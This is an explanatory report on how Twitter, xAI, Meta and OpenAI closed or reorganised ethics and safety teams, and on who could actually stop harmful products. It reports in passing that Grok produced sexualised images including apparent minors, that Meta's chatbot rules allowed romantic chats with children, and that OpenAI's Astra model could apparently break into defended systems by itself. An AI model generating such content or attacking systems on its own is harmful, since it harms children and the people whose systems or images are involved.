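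Twitter said it needed more analysis to decide "what, if any, changes" to make. There seems to be no public record of a ranking change resulting from the study, partly because the remedy was not obvious. Twitter could stop cropping photographs without offending anyone, but if right-wing politicians got more reach simply because they provoked more replies, correcting for that would have meant deliberately reducing the reach of one side. Jutta Williams, who managed the team's products, told Platformer that there was much more research to do, but Twitter dismissed the team a year later.

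### The dismissals of November 2022

On 4 November 2022 Musk cut almost half of Twitter's workforce, about 3,700 people. The Quint listed the ethics and human rights teams among the teams he had eliminated entirely. According to Gizmodo, Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email, and around half a dozen colleagues wrote that they had also lost their jobs. Musk said there was "no choice" because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

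Twitter's losses explain why it made large cuts, but not why it kept nobody on this team. If the company had halved its staff evenly, half the team would have stayed, so someone must have judged the ethics work dispensable. The choice was odd because, as Futurism pointed out, the team was working on making Twitter's algorithm more transparent, which Musk had called for. Other companies made similar cuts. Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team that September, as Fortune (2023) noted, and Microsoft cut its ethics and society team the following March.

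Musk had also dissolved the board, so executives who disagreed with him could no longer appeal to anyone above him. This mattered for the next two heads of trust and safety.

Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, stayed through the layoffs but resigned on 10 November. The day before, Twitter had begun selling the blue badge it had previously given to accounts whose identity it had checked. Impostors bought badges and posed as companies, and Twitter suspended sales within days. Roth later said in an interview that the launch had gone wrong in exactly the ways his staff had expected. In a New York Times essay that month, he wrote that a company whose owner set policy by decree had little need for a trust and safety department.

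His successor, Ella Irwin, told Reuters in December 2022 that Twitter was relying more on automation and favored limiting the spread of some harmful posts over removing them. She also said that Musk had told her staff to worry less about the effect of safety measures on growth and revenue. Irwin resigned on 1 June 2023. That day Musk publicly said Twitter had made a mistake by restricting a film about gender from the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. The timing suggests that the dispute contributed to her departure but doesn't prove it.

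### Who was responsible for Grok

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and merged it with X in March 2025. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, left that July without a successor, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Responsibility for images that users made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, and posted on X was now split between two groups of staff.

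X's safety employees had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation based largely on accounts from former employees. The safety employees also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters detected child abuse images mainly by matching them against a database of known ones, so they were poor at catching newly generated images.

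xAI's own safety team, which dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025. A few senior employees were responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, and says none gave a reason. Later that month the company built Grok's image editing into X, where anyone with an account could use it.

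The most senior person still at xAI who was responsible for safety seems to have been Jimmy Ba, a co-founder whom The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* calls the company's "research and safety lead". Ba left in February 2026. In a lawsuit that June, the former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleged that the company had fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Kim mainly blames Ba, whom he accuses of opposing safety measures and retaliating against employees, The American Bazaar reported. These are allegations, not court findings. In practice, much of the authority probably lay with Musk, who was often at xAI's offices pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok.

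The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that when users tricked the software, the company fixed the fault immediately.

The company first restricted image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account on X would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026).

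Outside pressure very likely forced these restrictions. Internal warnings had not produced them, and the company had a commercial reason to wait, since average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. The terms of the restrictions also suggest outside pressure. X said it would block the creation of such images of real people "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and the Post found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. A safety team worried about the women in the pictures would have had little reason to limit the block by jurisdiction.

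xAI then advertised for more safety staff. But in June International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. In November Oregon and Virginia sued X and its parent SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. They accused the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. A company spokesperson replied that protecting children was "non-negotiable", that the people responsible had worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly" once they succeeded. If the former employees' account is right, the company could have acted before the feature launched, when its own safety staff raised the problem.

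## Meta: ethics teams closed, legal duties kept

Between 2020 and 2023 Meta, known as Facebook until October 2021, broke up three teams that worked on the harms of its products. In the same period it changed how it chooses who sees housing advertisements, because the US government had sued it. An outside test found that the new system worked for housing advertisements, where a court was supervising the results, but did much less for job and credit advertisements, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily.

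### Civic integrity

Facebook's civic integrity team, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, worked on elections and on politically fragile countries such as Myanmar. In December 2020, Alex Heath of The Information reported that Facebook was dispersing the team's roughly 300 people. They moved into a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under Guy Rosen, a vice president. Facebook's stated reason was that a merged team could apply the election work to other problems.

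Before the November 2020 election, Facebook made several changes that users could notice. The Markup (2020) reported that it suspended political advertising and stopped recommending political groups, and that Instagram removed the "recent" tab from hashtag pages in the United States to slow the spread of false claims. These changes all fell within the civic integrity team's area, but it isn't publicly known who proposed each one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met the election staff regularly and may have asked for some of the changes himself.

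Most of the changes were temporary. Instagram restored the tab in early December, and Facebook withdrew many of its other election measures. Facebook had banned the original Stop the Steal group, which disputed Trump's defeat, but not dozens of similar ones. After rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, critics argued that Facebook had relaxed its measures too soon. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, replied that the temporary measures were a small part of a longer strategy and that responsibility lay with the people who broke the law.

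The change to group recommendations lasted longer. Three weeks after the riot, Zuckerberg said Facebook would keep political groups out of its recommendations for the long term and extend the policy worldwide. At most, the civic integrity team's earlier work made this decision easier, since the team no longer existed by then and the riot was sufficient reason for it.

Integrity staff had less success with the ranking of posts. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal described a ranking feature that promoted posts likely to travel through long chains of shares. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that this reduced false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it materially reduced user interaction, according to an internal note the Journal quoted. Facebook said the Journal's series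 mischaracterised its motives. The staff who made the proposal belonged to the wider integrity organisation, so the civic integrity team was not solely responsible for either outcome.

By 2022 about 60 people at Meta worked mainly on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Meta disputed the figure and said hundreds of people across more than 40 teams did election work. Chakrabarti, who had left by then, was more worried about the product. He complained that Meta's plans for the 2022 midterms mentioned no temporary ranking changes and called this "a big step backwards from 2020", according to *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a file by the campaign group Accountable Tech.

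### Responsible Innovation

Responsible Innovation had just over 20 members, including ethicists, who looked for possible harms in products before engineers built them. Margaret Stewart, Meta's top product design executive, oversaw the team.

The team's best-known advice concerned Facebook Dating. According to PC Gamer's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the team recommended leaving out a filter that would have let users sort possible partners by race. Facebook Dating launched without the filter. Some rival services had such filters, so a product manager copying them might well have included one. But Facebook was also facing complaints of racial discrimination in its advertising, and its lawyers would probably have objected too.

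There seems to be no public case of Meta launching a product that the team opposed. The team probably lost some arguments that never became public, because it gave its advice early and in private.

Meta closed the team in September 2022 while cutting costs in response to shrinking profits and a falling share price, Fortune (2022) reported. A spokesperson said Meta was still "committed to the team's goals", and most members moved to other teams, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*. Stewart announced her departure later that year and said she was "sad" about the reorganisation, Rappler reported.

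### How Responsible AI came to work on bias

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, traces the Responsible AI team from its beginnings. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal in March 2018, chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start the team. Quiñonero had led much of the work that brought machine learning into Facebook's advertisements and news feed. He began with five people and a vague brief to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. The team hoped to become the office that evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke its guidelines.

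The team never got that power. One early proposal was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and that many of the team's ideas remained academic. Engineers also normally tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if likes, comments and shares fell too far, so a model designed to make arguments less heated would often fail.

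In September 2018, after President Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation. He wanted to know how to remove bias from the models that moderate posts. Reducing bias became the team's priority, and the team got more staff and money. Hao concluded that Facebook favoured this work because it helped the company avoid regulation that might slow growth. Facebook disputed this and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

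When Hao asked why the team had not tried to change how posts were ranked to limit misinformation, Quiñonero said that was a job for other teams. A spokesperson said the work was spread across the teams with the relevant expertise. Hao found that none of them had a mandate to change the recommendation systems for that purpose. Rumman Chowdhury, who joined Twitter shortly afterwards, told Hao it was surprising to discuss fairness and inclusion while leaving out "the very real issues happening today".

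The team's main product was Fairness Flow, a tool that compares how accurately a model works for different groups, such as speakers with different accents. In 2021 its use was still largely optional, and no team working on the news feed or advertising had to run it. Employees' pay still depended on engagement and growth.

### The policy team's veto

Some people at Facebook could stop a model on grounds of fairness, but they worked in public policy. Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global policy, had a team that checked whether misinformation detectors affected conservative users more than liberal ones. According to a former researcher, the team would stop the launch of any detector that did and demand a change.

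The Responsible AI team took the opposite view of fairness in its written guidance. If 6% of conservative users' posts and 3% of liberal users' posts contained medical falsehoods, a good detector should flag twice as large a share of the conservative posts. To affect both groups equally, the detector would have to miss half of the conservative falsehoods or flag true posts by liberals. The researcher told Hao that policy staff had blocked a medical misinformation detector that noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and that the changes the staff wanted would have made it useless.

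A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern of such behaviour, said that press reports had mischaracterised individual cases, and declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. Many of the incidents also happened before engineers had Fairness Flow, so not all of them show policy staff overruling the ethics team. But if the researcher is right, Facebook was willing to let reviewers hold up a launch, and it gave that power to the people who managed its relations with politicians.

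### The end of Responsible AI

In June 2022 Meta reorganised its AI division and handed much of the work to its product groups. Meta (2022) said that a central organisation had given its AI staff leverage in some areas but made it hard for them to integrate with products. Responsible AI moved into the Social Impact team, which put it further from the engineers whose models it wanted to test.

Meta laid off some members of its Responsible AI team in 2023 and split up the rest that November. Some went to the generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesperson, said the company remained committed to "safe and responsible AI development" and that the change would help it meet future needs, McKay reported in *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*. Just before Britain's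 AI safety summit in early November, Meta had told the British government that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" (Meta, 2023).

The advertising system is the product this team most likely helped to change. Meta said in 2023 that it was using tools like Fairness Flow to look for faults in its advertising models. It is unclear how much the team contributed to the new system for housing ads. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) credits several dozen engineers, researchers, lawyers and policy staff, and the company's Civil Rights Team, but doesn't mention Responsible AI.

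### The housing lawsuit

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. In 2019, under a settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook stopped housing, job and credit advertisers from choosing people by sex, age or interests linked to race. But outside researchers were finding that the software could skew who saw an ad even when the advertiser had chosen a very broad audience.

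In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta's ad delivery software relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing, as Claims Journal reported, and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed.

That sum was small for a company of Meta's size, and the other terms mattered much more. Meta had until the end of 2022 to build a system that reduced the disparities. If the Justice Department found the system inadequate, the case would go to trial. An outside reviewer would check the results regularly, and the court could settle disputes over what information Meta had to provide. In January 2023 the department and Meta agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

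By then, Meta's staff had worked on fairness in advertising for several years. The lawsuit imposed a deadline and a measure of success that product managers could not waive.

### How the system works

Whenever a space for an advertisement appears on someone's screen, the advertisements aimed at that person compete in an automatic auction. Each one gets a score:

*total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score*

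The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. If the software predicts that men are more likely to click on an advertisement for a flat, it will tend to show the advertisement to men, even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

Meta's Variance Reduction System corrects for this while the advertisement is running:

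1. It estimates the make-up of the eligible audience, meaning the people who fit the landlord's criteria. It does so by counting all the advertisements, from any advertiser, that each group in this audience saw in the past 30 days.
2. It lets the new advertisement run for a set number of views without interfering.
3. It counts those views by sex and estimated race. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates it from surnames and postcodes. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy.
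4. It compares the actual audience with the eligible one. If a group is seeing too little of the advertisement, the system raises the bid for people whom it expects to help close the gap.
5. It counts again after the next batch of views and adjusts its strategy.

Variance, Meta's term for the size of this gap, is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the views. Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the views are 12%, 18%, 60% and 10%. The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 points, which add up to 20, so the variance is 10%. One view in ten would have to go to someone from a different group for the two audiences to match.

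The part of the system that adjusts bids is not given anyone's sex or race. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this part receives only a numerical summary of each person's past behaviour and data on which groups have had too few or too many views. It learned by trial and error which adjustments tend to reduce the gap. The summaries must correlate with sex and race to some degree for the system to identify whose bids to raise, and Meta concedes that they probably do.

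### What the compliance reports show

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, reviews the figures. The targets set the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for advertisements with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024:

| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Target share of advertisements | Result |
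|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including separate targets for advertisements with at least 300 views. However, about one in seven of the larger advertisements had a racial variance above 10%.

Guidehouse's agreement with Meta's figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guidehouse tested Meta's method only on artificial data. For the real advertisements, it recalculated the results from totals that Meta had supplied, so it could find an error in Meta's arithmetic much more easily than an error in the totals.

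Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, avoided this problem by buying advertisements. They ran 36 pairs, with the same picture, text and budget in each pair, and switched the system on for one of the two by labelling it as a housing advertisement. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs that tested for sex, the variance was already under 5% without the system, so there was less to correct.

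They then labelled an advertisement for a hair product, which the software tended to show to Black women, as a job or credit advertisement. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta had promised to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. With the housing label, about 43 to 44% of the views went to Black users, close to the researchers' estimate of 42% for the eligible audience. With the job and credit labels, the share was 55 to 60%, not far below the 60 to 65% without a label.

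This is the most useful comparison in Meta's record, because the company, software and advertisement were the same and the main difference was the legal duty. The researchers tested only one advertisement, three times under each label, and had to estimate the eligible audience from outside the company. Meta may also have had technical reasons for being more cautious with jobs and credit. But the simplest explanation is that Meta's engineers tuned the system until it met the housing targets and had no comparable targets for the other categories.

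The legal targets also have gaps. They count views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also count a small advertisement the same as a large one. Up to 19% of advertisements are allowed to miss the 10% racial target, and in a sample of political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% received 79% of all views. The researchers did not show that Meta exploits either gap.

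The system also reduced an advertisement's reach by about 10% on average and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by about 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues reduced these effects by splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, so Meta could probably have met the targets with less harm to advertisers and users.

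Roy Austin, who had built and led the civil rights team since 2021, left Meta in January 2025, the same week Zuckerberg ended its fact-checking programme (Axios, 2025). The housing system did not depend on Austin staying, because court oversight was due to continue for another 17 months. It isn't clear whether Meta has kept the system at the same strength since that oversight was due to end.

### Privacy officers the chief executive cannot dismiss

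A separate legal duty directly protects some of Meta's executives. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Facebook over privacy violations. In 2020 a federal court approved the settlement, which included a record $5 billion penalty.

The order requires Facebook to appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme. A privacy committee of independent board members must approve them, and only that committee, not Zuckerberg or any other employee, can remove them. An independent nominating committee selects the privacy committee's members, and removing one takes a supermajority vote. These protections were necessary because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could otherwise have replaced directors who displeased him.

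The compliance officers and Zuckerberg must separately certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order. Anyone who signs a false certificate can face civil and criminal penalties. Facebook must also review every new or changed product for privacy before launch and record its decisions.

None of the three ethics teams had this kind of legal protection. Management could close Responsible Innovation on its own, but abolishing the privacy reviews would break a federal order. That order covers only privacy, so it doesn't help an officer who thinks a ranking change will make users angrier. Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it left Facebook's business model unchanged and let the company decide how much data to collect.

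The officers' effect on particular products is hard to see because Meta does not publish the reviews. In 2023 the FTC said that an independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it proposed tightening the order, including by banning Meta from making money from minors' data. Meta called the proposal "a political stunt". The dispute continued in late 2026, when a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, had authority over the order, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The order has kept the posts and reviews in place, but having officers in secure posts did not prevent the weaknesses the assessor found.

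### Automating the reviews

The order requires reviews, but Meta has changed who does them. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a product change before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, for instance when the risks are new or the team asks for help, but no longer by default.

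Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues". The documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Automation applies rules consistently and gives human reviewers more time for serious changes by handling trivial ones. Its weakness, as with Microsoft's automated sorting, is that it relies on the product team's answers. Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employers do not mainly judge them on privacy. He added that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

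Meta then cut its risk staff in October 2025, laying off more than 100 people who worked on risk reviews, The New York Times reported. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, told employees in a memo that automated reviews were more consistent and that Meta no longer needed as many people in some roles. A spokesperson said the reorganisation reflected the programme's maturity and that Meta would maintain high compliance standards. Outsiders can't test that claim without knowing how often the software misses a risk that a person would have caught.

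### The chatbot rules

Human approval had also failed badly that year. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages setting out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children but barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, whom Reuters did not name, had approved the rules.

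Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised. Later that month, after a US senator had begun investigating, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers.

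Stone's explanation is not very reassuring, because several departments and the chief ethicist approved the rulebook and either missed the passages or agreed to them. The ethicist may have objected to these passages and lost, or may have approved the document as a whole without having written or closely examined every example. No public account from the ethicist settles this. Either way, the sign-off gave the rules an ethics executive's authority but did not protect the children, and it was a reporter's questions that led to the correction.

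### The 2026 settlement over young users

Meta accepted much broader limits a year later. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 29 states that the platforms harmed and addicted children (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). Other reports counted more states and territories. Under the settlement, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day, restrictions at night, and fewer notifications during school and sleeping hours.

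Stonelake (2026), in *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government*, pointed out that Meta had consistently disputed that its designs harm children, and agreed to enforceable limits on those designs only after years of litigation and with a federal trial under way. Stonelake, a former Meta director who has sued the company, is not a neutral source, but the sequence of events supports this account. Instagram has voluntarily let users hide the number of likes on posts since 2021, and under the settlement people under 18 will no longer see it by default. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, Meta has six months to comply, or less if its rivals sign up too.

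## OpenAI: departures, reorganisations and two delayed products

OpenAI shelved an erotic mode for ChatGPT in March 2026 after its advisers, some employees and some investors objected. In August it slowed work on a model called Astra because tests suggested that Astra could break into well-defended computer systems by itself. Between May 2024 and July 2026 the company closed three teams that worked on the long-term risks or purpose of its technology, and put its safety teams under its research division.

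### Who can hold back a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI that could cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards.

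An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and recommends what to do. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides. The group has no veto and, under the policy, cannot "filibuster", because the company's leaders can decide without it. They also choose its chair and appoint its members for one-year terms, so members who want to stay longer need the people they advise to reappoint them.

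The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. Altman left it in 2024, and its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI but not on the company's own board. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee can request delays to model releases. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said it had formally requested delays twice without meeting resistance, and that its questions had held up other releases.

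These are the clearest known cases of anyone at OpenAI using a veto, and the people who used it were board members, not ethics executives. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company, quoted the testimony and called it encouraging, but noted that the public knows little about when or why the committee acted. It also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff.

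### Teams and posts since 2024

| Team or post | Led by | Date of change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | May 2024 | Both resigned, and OpenAI moved the work into its wider research |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Brundage resigned, and the staff joined other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | February 2026 | The staff joined other teams, and Achiam became "chief futurist" |
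| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | July 2026 | OpenAI placed it under the vice president of research and safety |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | July 2026 | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |
| Head of ethics | Chloé Bakalar | August 2026 | Bakalar left after less than a year |

The Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sutskever left the same week as Leike but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

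Brundage's team advised on how OpenAI and the rest of the world should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full range of human abilities. He complained of growing restrictions on what he could publish and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he left the industry. OpenAI said independent research would let him have "an impact on a wider scale". According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), the company had also narrowed his job over the years. He first worked on methods for testing AI safety but ended up working only on a possible future AGI, away from the products OpenAI was about to release.

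Safety staff were also short of time. Meyer cited people familiar with GPT-4o's 2024 launch who said staff had only nine days to test its safety. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. When she left that September, the safety researchers lost the executive who heard their complaints, though it isn't known how often she sided with them.

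A review could also come too late. Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, NeuronFeed reported.

Mission Alignment was much smaller. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven employees promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity. There seems to be no public case of the team changing a product.

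OpenAI continued its safety work after these teams ended. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness. About 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial. These details are more useful than the general assurances Google and Meta gave when they broke up teams, though a headcount doesn't show whether any of the 200 could stop a launch.

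### Safety under research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. His teams had worked on aligning models with their developers' intentions and testing them for dangerous abilities. Jain took over temporarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

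Bakalar's departure became public in August. CTech reported that she had taken the post in August 2025, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* described her as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. There seems to be no public record of any product she changed or of her reason for leaving. A sole ethicist would have had to either examine a few products closely or give brief advice on many.

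Achiam also left that summer, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Several senior commercial executives left at about the same time, so disagreement over safety may not have been the cause. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quoted one source who saw the summer's departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders before OpenAI sold shares to the public. This was an anonymous judgement of a large group, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

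### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team tested whether models had dangerous abilities and designed ways to contain them. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for someone to lead this work from within Safety Systems, including running tests and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic the following February.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Scandinaro stayed at the company to study AI that improves itself. But an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety.

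The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not dispute the division of the work, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two accounts differ on whether people who work in different teams but answer to the same executive still make up a team. OpenAI has kept the most important part of the old arrangement if the leaders regularly compare results under Jain, but if they mostly work with the researchers around them, Jain may be the only person who sees all of a model's risks together. OpenAI's statement did not name a new head of preparedness.

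### Adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He said OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to treat adults like adults. His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on well-being and AI. The Journal also reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

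Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. TechSpot, citing the Journal, reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised. No public evidence settles whether the accusation was true or whether her opposition to the plan contributed to her dismissal.

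That same month OpenAI briefed the advisory council, whose members unanimously opposed the feature. They expected erotic chats to encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and thought children would find ways around the age check. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that the company could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

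The age check, meant to keep children out, used software to estimate users' ages instead of demanding identity documents from everyone. The Journal reported that the software at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate about 12 million would have got through. Making the software more cautious would have locked out more adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gave a lower figure, about 10%, which it applied to users in general.

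OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers added it to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Employees warned of compulsive use and of users drifting towards more extreme content.

OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch without a new date but said the feature was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments.

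### Who stopped adult mode

The technical failures probably prevented an early launch. If the age check and filters had worked by December, users would likely have had adult mode before the council met in January. These failures do not fully explain why OpenAI dropped the launch date altogether, because engineers can improve an age check and the company had been willing to wait.

Investors had a stronger influence on the decision in March. Some told the Financial Times that the feature offered a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the company was turning to productivity tools. In the same week OpenAI announced the closure of Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned. Because OpenAI was cutting consumer projects,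 it might well have cut adult mode even if nobody had raised an ethical objection.

The council did not have the power to stop the launch, since OpenAI had already announced its intention to proceed before hearing the members out. But the council may have influenced the terms on which OpenAI backed down, which included a promise of research on emotional attachment, the council's main concern. An investor worried about the brand, or an engineer trying to filter out illegal scenes, had no particular need for that research. Promising research is also a convenient way to drop an unpopular product, so the promise will be better evidence of the council's influence if OpenAI publishes the results and acts on them.

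Employees also deserve some credit, because someone inside the company had to measure the errors that made the plan look reckless. Beiermeister's share of the credit cannot be separated from everyone else's. She argued against the feature after Altman had publicly committed to it, and he gave it up about two months after her departure.

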